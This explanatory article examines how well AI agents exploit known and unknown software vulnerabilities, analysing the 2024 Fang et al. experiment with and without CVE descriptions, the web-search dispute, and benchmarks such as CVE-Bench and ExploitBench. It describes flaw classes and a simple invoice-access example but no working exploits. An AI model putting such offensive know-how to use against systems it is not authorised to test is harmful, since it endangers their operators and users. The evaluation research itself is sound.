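# Exploiting known and unknown software vulnerabilities as evidence of how well AI agents adapt

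## Known and unknown vulnerabilities, and the agents tested on them

AI agents are language models that act through software tools such as a web browser or a command line. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well these agents can break into software. In a common test, they install a program with a published flaw on isolated machines and set an agent to attack it. In some runs the agent receives a short public description of the flaw. In others it receives only the target and has to find the flaw itself. Agents have succeeded far more often with the description than without it. That difference bears on whether agents only carry out procedures that somebody else has worked out, or can also probe an unfamiliar system, notice that a guess has failed and form a better one.

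### A flaw, its exploit and its fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its makers did not intend. Suppose a customer logs in to a site that sells concert tickets, opens her invoice and sees that the page's address ends in the invoice number. She changes the number by one, and the site shows her a stranger's invoice. The site checked that she had logged in, but not that the invoice was hers.

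Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The ticket site's flaw qualifies on confidentiality alone, but a spelling mistake on the invoice would not qualify. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems as possible causes, as well as programming errors.

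An exploit is a working sequence of actions or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. On the ticket site, the exploit is logging in and changing a number. Real exploits can be much longer. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes a successful attack on a WordPress plugin in which the agent took 100 steps, 70 of them just to navigate the website.

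Finding a flaw is a separate step from exploiting it, although some sources use "exploiting" to cover both. BSA, a software industry group, defines an exploit as a program or sample code that uses a vulnerability, which excludes finding it. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) includes detection in exploiting. This section treats the two steps separately because an agent can find a flaw but fail to exploit it, or exploit a flaw it would never have found.

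People who discover a flaw commonly report it privately to the software's makers, who write a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw) before the flaw is made public. The CVE Program does not impose a single disclosure policy, but it lists an embargo period among the common elements of such policies, during which nobody publishes the flaw while the makers work on a fix. A patch protects only the systems whose operators install it, and many operators are slow to do so. Fang and colleagues describe a timeline in which someone discovers the flaw at time 0, the public learns of it at time 1, and a given system receives its patch at some later time *n*. Between 1 and *n*, the flaw is a one-day vulnerability (also called an n-day) on that system, meaning that it is publicly known but still exploitable.

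What an attacker reads during that window is usually an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Each entry has an identification number, a description and at least one public reference, according to NIST's *common vulnerabilities and exposures*, a glossary page from the US standards institute. IEEE, the engineers' association, put the catalogue at more than 230,000 entries as of 2025. The program's rules require each record to name at least one affected product and to give the type or cause of the flaw, if it is known. They also set aside numbers beginning "CVE-1900-" for examples, so the ticket site's entry might read:

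> CVE-1900-0001: ExampleTickets 3.2 and earlier does not check that a logged-in customer owns an invoice before displaying it, which allows any customer to read other customers' invoices.

This one sentence gives the product, the versions, the feature at fault, the missing check and the consequence. It does not explain where to find the invoice number or what to do with it. Fang and colleagues point out that many disclosures likewise contain no step-by-step instructions, so an attacker has to reconstruct the steps. A CVE description still removes most of the search. An agent that has read the entry above has no reason to spend time on the login form, the search box or the payment page.

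### Classes and instances

The ticket site's flaw is new in that nobody had written about that site before, but the kind of mistake behind it is old. According to OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a CWE entry identifies a type of vulnerability, while a CVE number identifies a specific vulnerability in a specific product. The ticket site's flaw belongs to the class in MITRE's *CWE-639*, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key. The worked example in that entry is a system that displays any invoice to anyone who asks for it by number. Real software has had similar flaws. One of the 14 vulnerabilities on which Zhu and colleagues tested their agents let any visitor to a PrestaShop online store download any customer's invoice.

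Three other classes come up repeatedly in experiments with agents:

- SQL injection: a site places a visitor's input into a database query without proper checks, so the visitor can run database commands of their own.
- Cross-site scripting (XSS): a site displays one user's input without cleaning it, so that a script hidden in the input runs in other users' browsers.
- Cross-site request forgery (CSRF): an attacker prepares a page or file that makes a logged-in user's browser send the site a command that the user never meant to give.

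Cross-site scripting, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery rank first, second and third in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

Vulnerabilities can be hard to find even when they belong to a well-known class. Zhu and colleagues give the example of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Researchers had described this class by 2011. Ten years later, attackers used a vulnerability of this kind against Microsoft, which spends about a billion dollars a year on security.

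Experimenters can hide a specific flaw from an agent, such as one site's failure to check who owns an invoice, but they cannot hide the class of flaw, because a model trained on a large body of public text has very likely read about it many times. Much of the search for an unknown flaw consists of trying known classes in many places until one works. How far such a search counts as adaptation depends on how the agent chooses its next attempt after a failure.

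### Three senses of "unknown"

Security people call an unknown flaw a "zero-day", but they disagree about who must be unaware of it. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* collects several definitions. Under one, from US government policy, neither the vendor nor the public knows of the flaw. Under another, the flaw becomes public before the vendor knows of it. A looser one requires only that the flaw become public before a fix exists. The page warns that two people can agree that something is a zero-day without realising that they define the term differently.

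Research on AI agents also uses "zero-day" in another sense. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a set of 40 published flaws in web applications, has a "zero-day" setting in which the agent receives its task but no information about the vulnerability. The flaw is already in a public database, so when a study calls a flaw zero-day, it helps to check who does not know about it.

A vulnerability may be unknown to the software's makers. Before anyone reports the ticket site's flaw, operators have no patch to install. If the public also doesn't know about the flaw when an agent finds it, the agent has found a genuine zero-day.

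A flaw may be unknown to the attacker even if the software's makers fixed it months ago and the catalogue has a full entry on it. Experimenters simulate a zero-day in this way, by testing an agent on a published flaw without giving it the description. This works only if the agent cannot look the answer up, so Zhu and colleagues, in their 2024 work on agent teams, made sure by hand that their agents did not search for the vulnerabilities online.

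A vulnerability may also be unknown to the model, meaning absent from its training data. Developers state a knowledge cutoff, and they say the training data contains nothing from after that date. If the catalogue published the ticket site's entry before the cutoff, the model may have learned the description in training and may still know it when the prompt leaves it out.

| Situation | Do the makers know? | Does the agent receive a description? | Could the flaw be in the training data? |
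|---|---|---|---|
| One-day vulnerability, description supplied | Yes | Yes | If published before the cutoff |
| Simulated zero-day, published before the cutoff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simulated zero-day, published after the cutoff | Yes | No | No, if the stated cutoff is right |
| Genuine zero-day | No | No, since none exists | Only its class |

Even when a published flaw's description is withheld from an agent, the model's training data may cover the flaw unless it postdates the training cutoff. The version of GPT-4 that Fang and colleagues used had a cutoff of 6 November 2023, and 11 of their 15 vulnerabilities came later, leaving four that its training data could have covered. All 14 vulnerabilities in the 2024 study of agent teams postdated the stated cutoff of the GPT-4 model tested. The flaws in CVE-Bench date from between 1 May and 14 June 2024, so they were new to models trained before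 then, but the training data of later models may include them. Whether a flaw is new therefore depends on the model, and a test set loses its novelty as new models arrive.

The CVE Program's rules require a public reference to a flaw to exist by the time its catalogue entry is published. Some text about the flaw may therefore have been online, and available for training, before the publication date on its CVE entry.

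### How an agent works

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it acts through a tool, reads the result and acts again. On the ticket site, an agent given no description of the flaw might log in, open an invoice and notice the number in the page's address. It might then hypothesize that the site does not check who owns an invoice, and test this by requesting the next number. If the site returns a stranger's invoice, the agent has found and exploited the flaw with the same request. If the site refuses, the agent has evidence against its hypothesis. It could then try the same idea on the page for downloading tickets, turn to another class of flaw, or keep sending much the same request.

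The program around the model is called its scaffold. It supplies the tools, memory and prompts, and divides the work when several copies of the model are used. Fang and colleagues wrote theirs in only 91 lines of code, and it let the model browse the web, use a terminal, get web search results, edit files and run code. An experiment always tests the model and scaffold together, so a poor result may be due to either.

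Context limits, which cap how much text a model can take in at once, constrain this kind of work more than most because web pages are long. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, the average run used 347,000 input tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and 1,700 output tokens. Most of the input was web pages and terminal logs returned by tools. Zhu and colleagues name the rapid growth of the context as one reason a single agent struggles with long attacks, and they stripped images and styling from each page before passing it to the model. An agent that has to search gathers pages from many dead ends, so it may reach its context limit while it still has ideas to try. A success rate alone does not distinguish this kind of failure from running out of ideas.

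### Counting successes

Researchers usually give an agent several attempts at each flaw and report pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed, and pass@5, the share of flaws the agent exploits at least once in five attempts.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of three flaws. It exploits flaw A all five times, flaw B once and flaw C never. Six of its 15 attempts succeeded, so pass@1 is 40%. It exploited two of the three flaws at least once, so pass@5 is 67%. If every attempt at every flaw had the same independent chance *p* of success, the expected pass@5 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or 92% for *p* = 0.4. The example falls well short of that because five of the six successes were on the same easy flaw. Pass@1 and pass@5 can also differ widely in practice. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 with descriptions of the flaws succeeded in 40% of its attempts and reached a pass@5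 of 86.7%.

Zhu and colleagues treat pass@5 as the primary measure because an attacker needs to get in only once. That is sensible for measuring danger but less well suited to measuring adaptation. An agent that picks one class of flaw at the start of each attempt and never switches may still pick five different classes over five fresh attempts. If one of them is right, the agent scores a success without having revised anything.

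The criteria for success also vary. In the two 2024 studies, the researchers checked by hand whether the agent had exploited the vulnerability. For CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues built an automatic grader that accepts any of eight outcomes, such as altering the database or logging in as the administrator, so an agent can succeed by a route the researchers did not anticipate.

### Why compare two success rates

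Comparing an agent's results with and without the vulnerability description could be a clean experiment, because the model, the scaffold and the flaws stay the same and only one piece of text changes. The resulting difference in success rate is the description gap. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, pass@5 fell from 87% with the description to 7% without it.

The gap can be read as evidence of how well an agent adapts. With the description, an agent knows which feature of the target is at fault and what kind of mistake its makers made. Without it, the agent can learn these facts only by trying things on the target and using the results to decide what to try next. An agent that does this well should succeed almost as often without the description, while one that can only carry out what a text has already laid out should rarely succeed.

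The size of the gap may not show how well an agent adapts. A capable agent could show a wide gap because the search was too large for its context or its number of attempts. The gap could also be narrow for an agent that is bad at revising its approach, if its model was trained on the vulnerability's catalogue entry. This leaves open how much of the gap comes from an inability to learn from failure, and how much from everything else that changes when an agent has to search.

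## The 2024 experiment with and without vulnerability descriptions

Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang, computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, published their study of one-day vulnerabilities in April 2024. Until then, research on hacking agents had relied mainly on toy websites and capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice puzzles for security specialists. Their main result was that an agent could attack real software if it had the CVE description. The runs without descriptions were a follow-up, which the paper covers in only a few paragraphs.

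The successful agent ran on GPT-4, and its scores no longer reflect what AI can do. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits on its own from 18 recent Firefox security patches. The 2024 experiment is still worth studying closely because later studies repeat its comparison, and because the paper gives details about the drop beyond the two headline percentages.

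### Fifteen reproducible flaws

Fourteen of the 15 flaws came from the CVE catalogue. The other, ACIDRain, came from a 2017 academic paper. It exploits the timing of database operations. If a shop's software handles two nearly simultaneous requests carelessly, an attacker may be able to spend the same money twice. Thieves used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers recreated it on WooCommerce, a widely used program for running online shops.

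Five of the flaws were cross-site scripting, two were cross-site request forgery and one was SQL injection. Four others let an attacker run their own code on the target machine. The set also included a flaw that leaked a secret key from a ticket reservation system and one that let a program escape from its container, the isolated environment meant to confine it. Eight of the 15 were rated "high" or "critical" in severity.

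The researchers needed to install each flawed program themselves, which ruled out closed-source software. They also dropped flaws they could not reproduce because of unspecified dependencies, broken containers or CVE descriptions with too little detail. The remaining descriptions were informative enough for the researchers to work from, and they probably help an agent more than a typical catalogue entry would. The selection may therefore have widened the gap between the agent's results with and without descriptions.

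### Ten models and two scanners

Fang and colleagues ran ten models in the same scaffold: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and eight open models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The scaffold used ReAct, a design in which the model reasons about each action before taking it. Its tools included web search, which later became the main point of dispute. The prompt was 1,056 tokens long and encouraged the agent to be creative, persist and try different approaches. The agent could also retrieve the CVE description. The ACIDRain flaw has no catalogue entry, and a diagram in the paper shows that the researchers named the attack in the agent's instructions.

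They also tried ZAP and Metasploit, two open-source vulnerability scanners that penetration testers use. Both scored zero, but this is a weak benchmark for the agent. The scanners could not run on several of the targets, such as a flaw in a Python package, and the researchers point out that scanners do not exploit flaws autonomously.

With descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts, while the other nine models exploited none. Fang and colleagues suggest that this may be an emergent capability, meaning one that appears in stronger models but not weaker ones, though they say the idea needs more investigation. They also observed that the weaker models seemed much worse at using tools. A model that cannot operate a browser will fail even if it understands the CVE description, so the nine scores of zero are weak evidence of how well those models understood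 the descriptions. Removing the descriptions could not have lowered those scores. The researchers tested only GPT-4 without descriptions, so the study measures the effect of removing them for one model in one scaffold.

GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of its attempts, or about 30 of 75, and these successes were spread over 13 flaws. If every attempt had had the same 40% chance of success, the expected number of flaws exploited at least once would have been 13.8. The actual number is close to that, which suggests that a few easy flaws did not account for most of the successes.

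The two failures had little to do with understanding the flaw. On Iris, a web platform for security incident responders, the pages depend heavily on JavaScript, and the agent kept trying to use forms and buttons before taking the steps that made them available. The other target was HertzBeat, a monitoring tool whose detailed description is in Chinese. The researchers guessed that this confused the agent, which was working from an English prompt. The agent failed on both targets despite having a description, so some failures without descriptions may also have had mundane causes.

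### What changed when the researchers removed the descriptions

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws. Fang and colleagues do not report the share of individual attempts that succeeded. GPT-4 had five attempts at each flaw, so between one and five of its 75 attempts succeeded, a rate of 1.3% to 6.7%.

| GPT-4's results | With descriptions | Without descriptions |
|---|---|---|
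| Flaws exploited at least once in five attempts | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 40% | Not reported; 1.3% to 6.7% by arithmetic |
| Flaws correctly identified at least once | Supplied to the agent | 5 of 15 (33.3%) |
| Average actions per attempt | 24.3 | 21.3 |

The drop in the success rate also raises the cost of each successful exploit. An average attempt with a description cost $3.52 at the prices of the time, so at a 40% success rate each exploit cost $8.80. The researchers estimated that a human expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour, and they stress that such figures only indicate trends. If attempts without descriptions cost about the same, all 75 together cost $264, or between $53 and $264 per success, so the agent was cheaper than the estimated expert only when someone had already found and described the flaw.

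To understand the drop, Fang and colleagues counted how often GPT-4 identified the correct vulnerability without being told. To their surprise, it identified five, a third of the total, but it exploited only one of the five.

The researchers give a second identification rate, 55.6%, for the flaws published after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. There were 11 such flaws, and GPT-4 identified only five flaws in the entire set, so the rate could be at most 45.5%. The researchers do not explain the figure, but they may have divided five by nine, the number of post-cutoff flaws that GPT-4 exploited when it had descriptions. If so, all five identified flaws came after the cutoff, and GPT-4 identified none of the four older ones that its training data could have covered.

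Fang and colleagues were also surprised that attempts without descriptions took slightly fewer actions, since searching for an unknown flaw ought to take longer than attacking a known one. They suspect that the model's context limit was part of the reason. Kang speculated to TechRepublic that GPT-4 "gives up more easily" without a description because it has no guidance on which path to take. Kang's explanation would be stronger evidence against the agent's ability to adapt, because it would mean that the agent stopped looking even though its prompt encouraged it to persist.

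The action counts for individual flaws slightly favor Kang's explanation. With descriptions, the agent never succeeded on Iris or HertzBeat, and its attempts averaged 38.2 and 36.2 actions. Without descriptions, almost every attempt failed, and the average was only 21.3 actions. So the agent could continue a failing attempt for much longer than it usually did without a description. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two flaws, and because large web pages can fill the context in a few actions.

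Fang and colleagues also looked at how the agent behaved on particular flaws, including one that combined cross-site request forgery with running code on the target. Without the description, the agent began by listing attacks that might work, such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting. It then typically picked one class and tried variations of it, such as several forms of SQL injection, without going back to try a different class. The researchers attributed this to the scaffold, which could not give each class to a separate helper agent. About two months later, they tested that remedy in the agent teams that Zhu and colleagues describe.

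However, a model in a single-agent loop can still switch approaches. GPT-4 had written a list of alternatives, and its prompt encouraged it to try different approaches, so the missing helpers cannot be the whole explanation. This pattern is the study's most direct evidence of how the agent responded to failure, but it is anecdotal because the researchers do not report how many attempts followed it.

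### Finding the flaw and following through

The identification count makes it possible to split the agent's success rate into two parts:

P(success) = P(identify) × P(exploit, given identified)

Here P(identify) is the share of flaws that the agent identifies, and P(exploit, given identified) is the share of those that it exploits. The equation holds only if the agent never exploits a flaw without identifying it. Without descriptions, the two probabilities are 5/15 and 1/5, and their product is the observed success rate of 1/15. With descriptions, the researchers have already identified the flaws for the agent, so P(identify) is roughly 1 and P(exploit, given identified) is roughly the observed success rate of 13/15.

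Without descriptions, GPT-4's overall success rate fell by a factor of 13. The number of flaws identified fell by a factor of 3, from 15 to five, and follow-through, the share of identified flaws that GPT-4 exploited, fell by a factor of about 4.3, from 13/15 to 1/5. Taken at face value, these numbers make follow-through the larger problem. Fang and colleagues instead concluded from the drop that determining the vulnerability is extremely challenging. At the rate it achieved with descriptions, GPT-4 would have exploited about 4.3 of the five flaws it identified, but it exploited only one. If its chance of success on each flaw were still 13/15, a result that low would occur about once in 700 experiments.

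The comparison is unfair, though. With the descriptions, GPT-4 was told about each flaw in all five attempts, and the figure of 13/15 counts a flaw as exploited if any of the five succeeded. Without them, it had to find the flaw again in each attempt. A flaw counted as identified if GPT-4 recognised it in at least one attempt, so for some flaws it may have had only one chance to build an exploit after identifying the flaw.

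Suppose it identified each of the five flaws in exactly one attempt. The relevant rate would then be the 40% success rate of single attempts with descriptions, which predicts two exploited flaws. One or none would occur about a third of the time, so observing one is unremarkable. The prediction changes quickly if GPT-4 recognised the flaws more often:

| Attempts in which GPT-4 identified each of the five flaws | Expected number exploited | Chance of exploiting one or none |
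|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 34% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.02% |

The calculation assumes the same 40% rate for every flaw and every attempt, which can only be roughly true, but it shows why it matters how often GPT-4 recognised each flaw. If GPT-4 usually recognised a flaw once in five attempts, it mostly failed to find flaws, and exploited those it found about as well as it did with descriptions. If it recognised the same flaws repeatedly, something else went wrong after it had the right idea. Fang and colleagues do not report the number of attempts in which GPT-4 identified each flaw, so the published data do not show which explanation is right.

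They also do not say what counted as identifying a vulnerability. On the ticket site from the previous section, an agent might suspect that some page fails to check who owns what, without working out that the invoice page is at fault. A generous grader would credit it with identifying the right class of vulnerability. The agent would still have most of the site to search, while one with the CVE description would know to start with the invoices. Some apparent failures to exploit an identified vulnerability would then be unfinished searches. The agent's habit of listing possible attacks and pursuing only one raises a similar problem. If listing the right class counted as a correct identification, the agent may have "identified" flaws that it never tried to exploit.

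Timing could matter too, because an agent that recognises the flaw on its twentieth action has much less context left than one given the vulnerability description at the start. If the first agent then ran out of context, its failure would look like an inability to build the exploit.

### How much fifteen flaws can establish

With a sample this small, the percentages are imprecise. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed count. The interval is 59.5% to 98.3% for 13 successes out of 15, and 0.2% to 31.9% for one out of 15. The two intervals do not overlap.

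A paired test makes better use of the data because the researchers tried the same 15 flaws under both conditions. McNemar's exact test uses only the flaws on which the two conditions gave different results. If descriptions made no difference, each of those flaws would be equally likely to favour either condition. Fang and colleagues do not identify the one flaw that GPT-4 exploited without a description. If it was among the 13 that GPT-4 also exploited with one, the results differed on 12 flaws, all in favour of the description. The probability of a split this uneven in either direction is 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005. If it was one of the other two flaws, the split was 13 to 1 and the probability is about 0.0018.

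The test assumes that the outcome on one flaw is independent of the outcome on another, but two of the WordPress flaws share a CVE number, and the agent may have met the same obstacles on both. The test also assumes that only the description changed between the two sets of runs, but the researchers do not say whether they ran both sets in the same period or on the same version of GPT-4. They also graded the results by hand, presumably knowing which condition they were looking at. These problems seem unlikely to explain why the results for 12 flaws all differed in the same direction, so the description made a real difference within this sample.

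The size of the effect is less certain. If GPT-4's one success without a description was on a flaw that it could also exploit with one, then it exploited 12 of the 15 flaws only when it had the description. The exact interval for 12 out of 15 runs from about 52% to 96%. This range assumes that the flaws are a random sample of some larger population, but they were a hand-picked set of open-source flaws that the researchers managed to reproduce. Shanchieh Yang, a research director at the Rochester Institute of Technology, made a similar objection when Gregory (2024) interviewed him for an IBM blog. He called the 87% an overstatement that generalised too far, and noted that it depends on how many times the researchers tried. The paper does report a lower figure, 40%, for single attempts, which answers part of his complaint. Kang later acknowledged the problem of unrepresentative test sets. In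 a 2025 talk on CVE-Bench, a larger set that he built with Zhu and colleagues, he reported that agents could exploit only 10–15% of its flaws.

### The dispute over web search

The agent's web search tool raises a different doubt. Ten days after the paper appeared, the security researcher Chris Rohlf reported in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that he had found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. He described all of them as very simple, and most as no more than a few lines of code. They were easy to find because the US government's National Vulnerability Database links to them from its entry for each flaw, which is often the first web search result. An agent with the description and a search engine could have found a working exploit and adapted it to the target.

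If so, the experiment measured something other than what the paper's title suggests. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was showing its value in automation by joining existing content and pieces of code. He saw no evidence in the paper that the model had analysed the flaws and worked out exploits itself. He proposed a better test, in which the model would receive the description but have no internet access. He tried this once, and GPT-4 failed because the description left out a technical detail that the public exploits contain.

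Rohlf does not name the flaw, but the missing detail matches the container escape. GPT-4's attempts at that flaw averaged 10.6 actions, the fewest for any of the 15 flaws. The runs could have been short because the model had a ready-made exploit or because the flaw takes only a few steps to exploit. Rohlf's test is also inconclusive, because it was a single trial and he does not say that he gave the model a live target. An agent with a terminal could perhaps have discovered the missing detail by experiment, which is the kind of adaptation at issue.

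Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, was also unconvinced. He told The Stack that the paper contained "no real evidence" and complained that it did not explain how the agent carried out its exploits. Outsiders could not check this themselves, because the researchers released neither the agent's code nor records of its runs. OpenAI had asked them not to publish the prompts, so they offered them only on request. A table in a later revision of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) lists the study, along with two others from the same group, as having no sources or prompts available.

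Kang discussed web access with TechRepublic, although the article does not mention Rohlf. He confirmed that the agent could reach the internet and any public information about exploiting the vulnerabilities, but argued that this information would not be enough without advanced AI. He said that many real vulnerabilities have information about them online, and that exploiting them still takes some knowledge of computer science. He used "autonomous" to mean that GPT-4 could make a plan to exploit a vulnerability. In Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories*, he said that the agent could not yet do anything beyond an expert human's abilities. In Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own*, he said that the aim had been to show trends and that readers had taken the work as a stronger statement about current agents than he intended.

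Part of this disagreement is about what counts as exploiting flaws autonomously. Rohlf requires the agent to find the flaws and generate the exploits itself, while Kang requires only that it plan and carry out the attack, with whatever help it finds online. The finding holds under Kang's definition, and it matters for security because real attackers can also use a search engine, and a copied exploit can still compromise an unpatched system.

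It is unclear how many of the 13 flaws GPT-4 exploited by copying, but some evidence suggests that it did not copy every exploit. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws, and GPT-4 failed on only two, so it must have exploited at least two for which he found none. The nine other models had the same search tool and descriptions but exploited nothing, so access to the material was not enough, although their trouble with tools may explain this. Some exploits may also not have been online when the agent ran, since Rohlf searched in late April and Axios reported that the team had done most of its testing in January. The January date is puzzling, however, because the paper dates 11 of the flaws between 31 January and 18 March.

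This evidence doesn't show that GPT-4 worked out most of its exploits itself. Rohlf established that the agent could have copied many of them, and the researchers published nothing that rules this out. Some of the 13 successes may have been closer to following a published procedure. The success rate with descriptions is therefore a sound measure of what the whole system achieved with internet access, but not of how well GPT-4 turns a short description into an exploit.

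Fang and colleagues do not say whether they switched off web search when they removed the descriptions. If it stayed on, it could only have helped the agent, for instance by letting it look up known flaws in the software it was attacking, so it can't explain the low score without descriptions. But the high score with descriptions might have been lower without web search, which would have narrowed the gap.

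A description also helps an agent with a search engine more than one without. Besides explaining what is wrong with the target, it gives the product name and the type of flaw, which are good search terms for finding a published exploit. Removing the descriptions may have taken away both that explanation and the easiest way to find a ready-made attack. If so, the gap partly measures how much harder it is to look up an answer without knowing what to search for.

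Running both conditions again without web search would separate these effects, although the model might still remember some exploits from training. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) acknowledges this risk for its own results. Counting the attempts in which GPT-4 opened a page containing an exploit would also have done much to settle the dispute.

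## Following a recipe and revising a hypothesis

An agent that copies a published exploit gets the same score as one that works out the attack itself, so GPT-4's success rate could not settle the dispute over its web searches. Telling the two agents apart requires looking at what each does after something goes wrong.

### Signs of adaptation

An agent follows a recipe when it carries out a procedure from a description, a document or its own memory without changing the procedure in response to the target. An agent that copies commands from a document, as OpenAI's model o3 has done, is following a recipe until it changes them.

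Adaptation requires a hypothesis about the target, a result that counts against it, and a next action that the result makes more sensible than it was before. The agent may state the hypothesis or only imply it by what it tries. Suppose an agent asks the ticket site for a stranger's invoice, and the site refuses with a message that mentions the logged-in customer's account number. The agent infers that the site compares account numbers, so it looks for a page that takes the account number from the visitor instead of from the login. This is adaptation even if the search fails, because the agent had no particular reason to look for such a page before the refusal.

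Other responses to the same refusal can look similar. The agent might ask for fifty more invoices in the same way, which is persistence. GPT-4 did something like this in 2024 when it kept to one class of attack. A fresh run might begin with the search box, but only by chance, since it has no record of the refusal. Or the agent might move to the next entry on a list of common flaws. It has changed its hypothesis, but it would have tried the same entry after any other refusal too.

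An experimenter could check for this by restoring the agent to the moment before the refusal, replacing the refusal with one that suggests a different next step, and seeing whether the agent's next action changes. Repeating the test several times would separate a real change from random variation. Reading the agent's explanations is a weaker check, because a model can give a reason for a step it would have taken anyway.

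Some recipes have branches. A manual might list what to try after each error message, for example, and an agent following it would pass the check without working anything out. So the experimenter also needs to know which documents the agent has read, but can only guess at what the model remembers from training.

### A website with 120 hypotheses

How much adaptation helps depends on how much a failed test reveals. Suppose a website has 20 pages, and one page has a single flaw from one of six classes the agent can test for. That makes 20 × 6 = 120 hypotheses, which we assume are equally likely. The agent can do five tests in each run, and each test checks one hypothesis.

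If the agent tests five different hypotheses at random in each run, it finds the flaw in 5/120 of its runs, or about 4%. The chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − 5/120)⁵, or about 19%. If the runs share a memory, the agent never repeats a test, so it covers 25 different hypotheses and succeeds 25/120 of the time, or about 21%. Remembering every failure raises its chance of success by less than two percentage points. The first failed test rules out only one hypothesis, which raises the chance of each of the others from 1 in 120 to 1 in 119.

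The agent needs far fewer tests if each one can rule out a whole page or a whole class. Finding the page then takes at most 19 tests and finding the class at most five, for a total of 24. If every test were a yes/no probe that halved the remaining possibilities, seven would be enough, because seven answers can distinguish 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. Memory would also become far more valuable. Five such probes in one run leave about four hypotheses, so an agent that keeps its notes finishes in its second run, while one that loses them has to start over and narrows the list only to about four each time.

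| What one test can rule out | Do the runs share a memory? | Result of five runs with five tests each |
|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis | No | 19% chance of finding the flaw |
| One hypothesis | Yes | 21% chance of finding the flaw |
| A whole page or a whole class | Yes | Certain to find it, in at most 24 tests |
| Half of the remaining hypotheses | Yes | Certain to find it, in at most 7 tests |

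A real site may have several flaws or none, and a test can miss a flaw if the agent sends the wrong input. Some tests take much longer than others, and the agent rarely has a test that splits the possibilities in half.

In practice, some hypotheses are also more likely than others. An experienced attacker would look at the invoice page early, because programmers often forget to check who owns a document. If an agent's training put the right answer among its first five guesses half the time, it would succeed in half its runs without learning anything from the target. A high success rate for agents given no description of the vulnerability can therefore come from good first guesses as well as from good revisions.

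Adapting helps only when a failed test gives information about other hypotheses, which depends partly on the target. If one shared piece of code checks ownership on all 20 pages of the ticket site, a refusal on the invoice page is evidence about the other 19. If a different programmer wrote each page, the refusal reveals little about the rest, and even a perfect reasoner has to test them one by one. Failure on such a site therefore doesn't show that an agent is bad at adapting.

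### Known does not mean easy

Finding an unknown flaw does not always require adapting. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of mutated inputs and check for crashes, can find flaws before anyone knows of them and without any explicit hypothesis about where they are. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, mention a collection of more than 5,000 reproducible vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source software.

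Many fuzzers do use feedback. They keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program and mutate those further, so earlier results influence later tests. If we loosely treat each input as a hypothesis that this mutation will reach something new, a fuzzer adapts a little. But it does not infer why an input failed, and it can work without doing so because each test takes so little time and computation. With 120 hypotheses and time for 120 tests, there is no need to reason about the order. An agent that can make only a few dozen attempts before its context fills up has much more to gain from learning from each one.

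The first half of the assumption fails too, since many CVE descriptions give no steps. CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities, gave agents a description of each flaw and the program's source code, and asked for an input that triggers the flaw. Lee and Brumley put the best result at 20%. This shows that the agents could rarely follow a description as a recipe, but not that the task required adaptation, since the failures could have many causes.

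Many exploits also require more than triggering a flaw. An attacker can tell from a crash that something in the program's memory has gone wrong, but needs different skills to turn that error into control of the program.

### Climbing from a patch to an exploit

ExploitBench (May 2026) tests how far an agent can get in exploiting a known flaw without being given an exploit. Seunghyun Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the agent receives a short description, the patch, V8's source code and ordinary programming tools. It has no internet access, so it cannot look up a public exploit, as Rohlf suspected GPT-4 of doing.

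Lee and Brumley split exploitation into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers that range from executing the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. An automatic grader runs each submission against V8 several times, with a different memory layout each time, so an exploit that depends on a fixed memory address fails. Each model gets three runs per flaw, with 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call.

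The agent can submit any number of times, and the grader reports which capabilities each submission has demonstrated. If an attempt at full control fails, the agent can therefore tell which steps of the attack already work. The 120-hypothesis agent couldn't learn this much from its failures.

The lowest tiers require little adaptation. The patch shows where the faulty code is, and Lee and Brumley acknowledge that many patches include a test that already triggers a basic capability. At higher tiers, the agent has to turn the flaw into control over V8's memory and then get past the sandbox, which separates this memory from the rest of the process. The patch does not explain how to do either.

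The researchers ran nine models, with and without "nudges". The table shows results for three of the models and counts a flaw if the model reached the tier in at least one of three runs.

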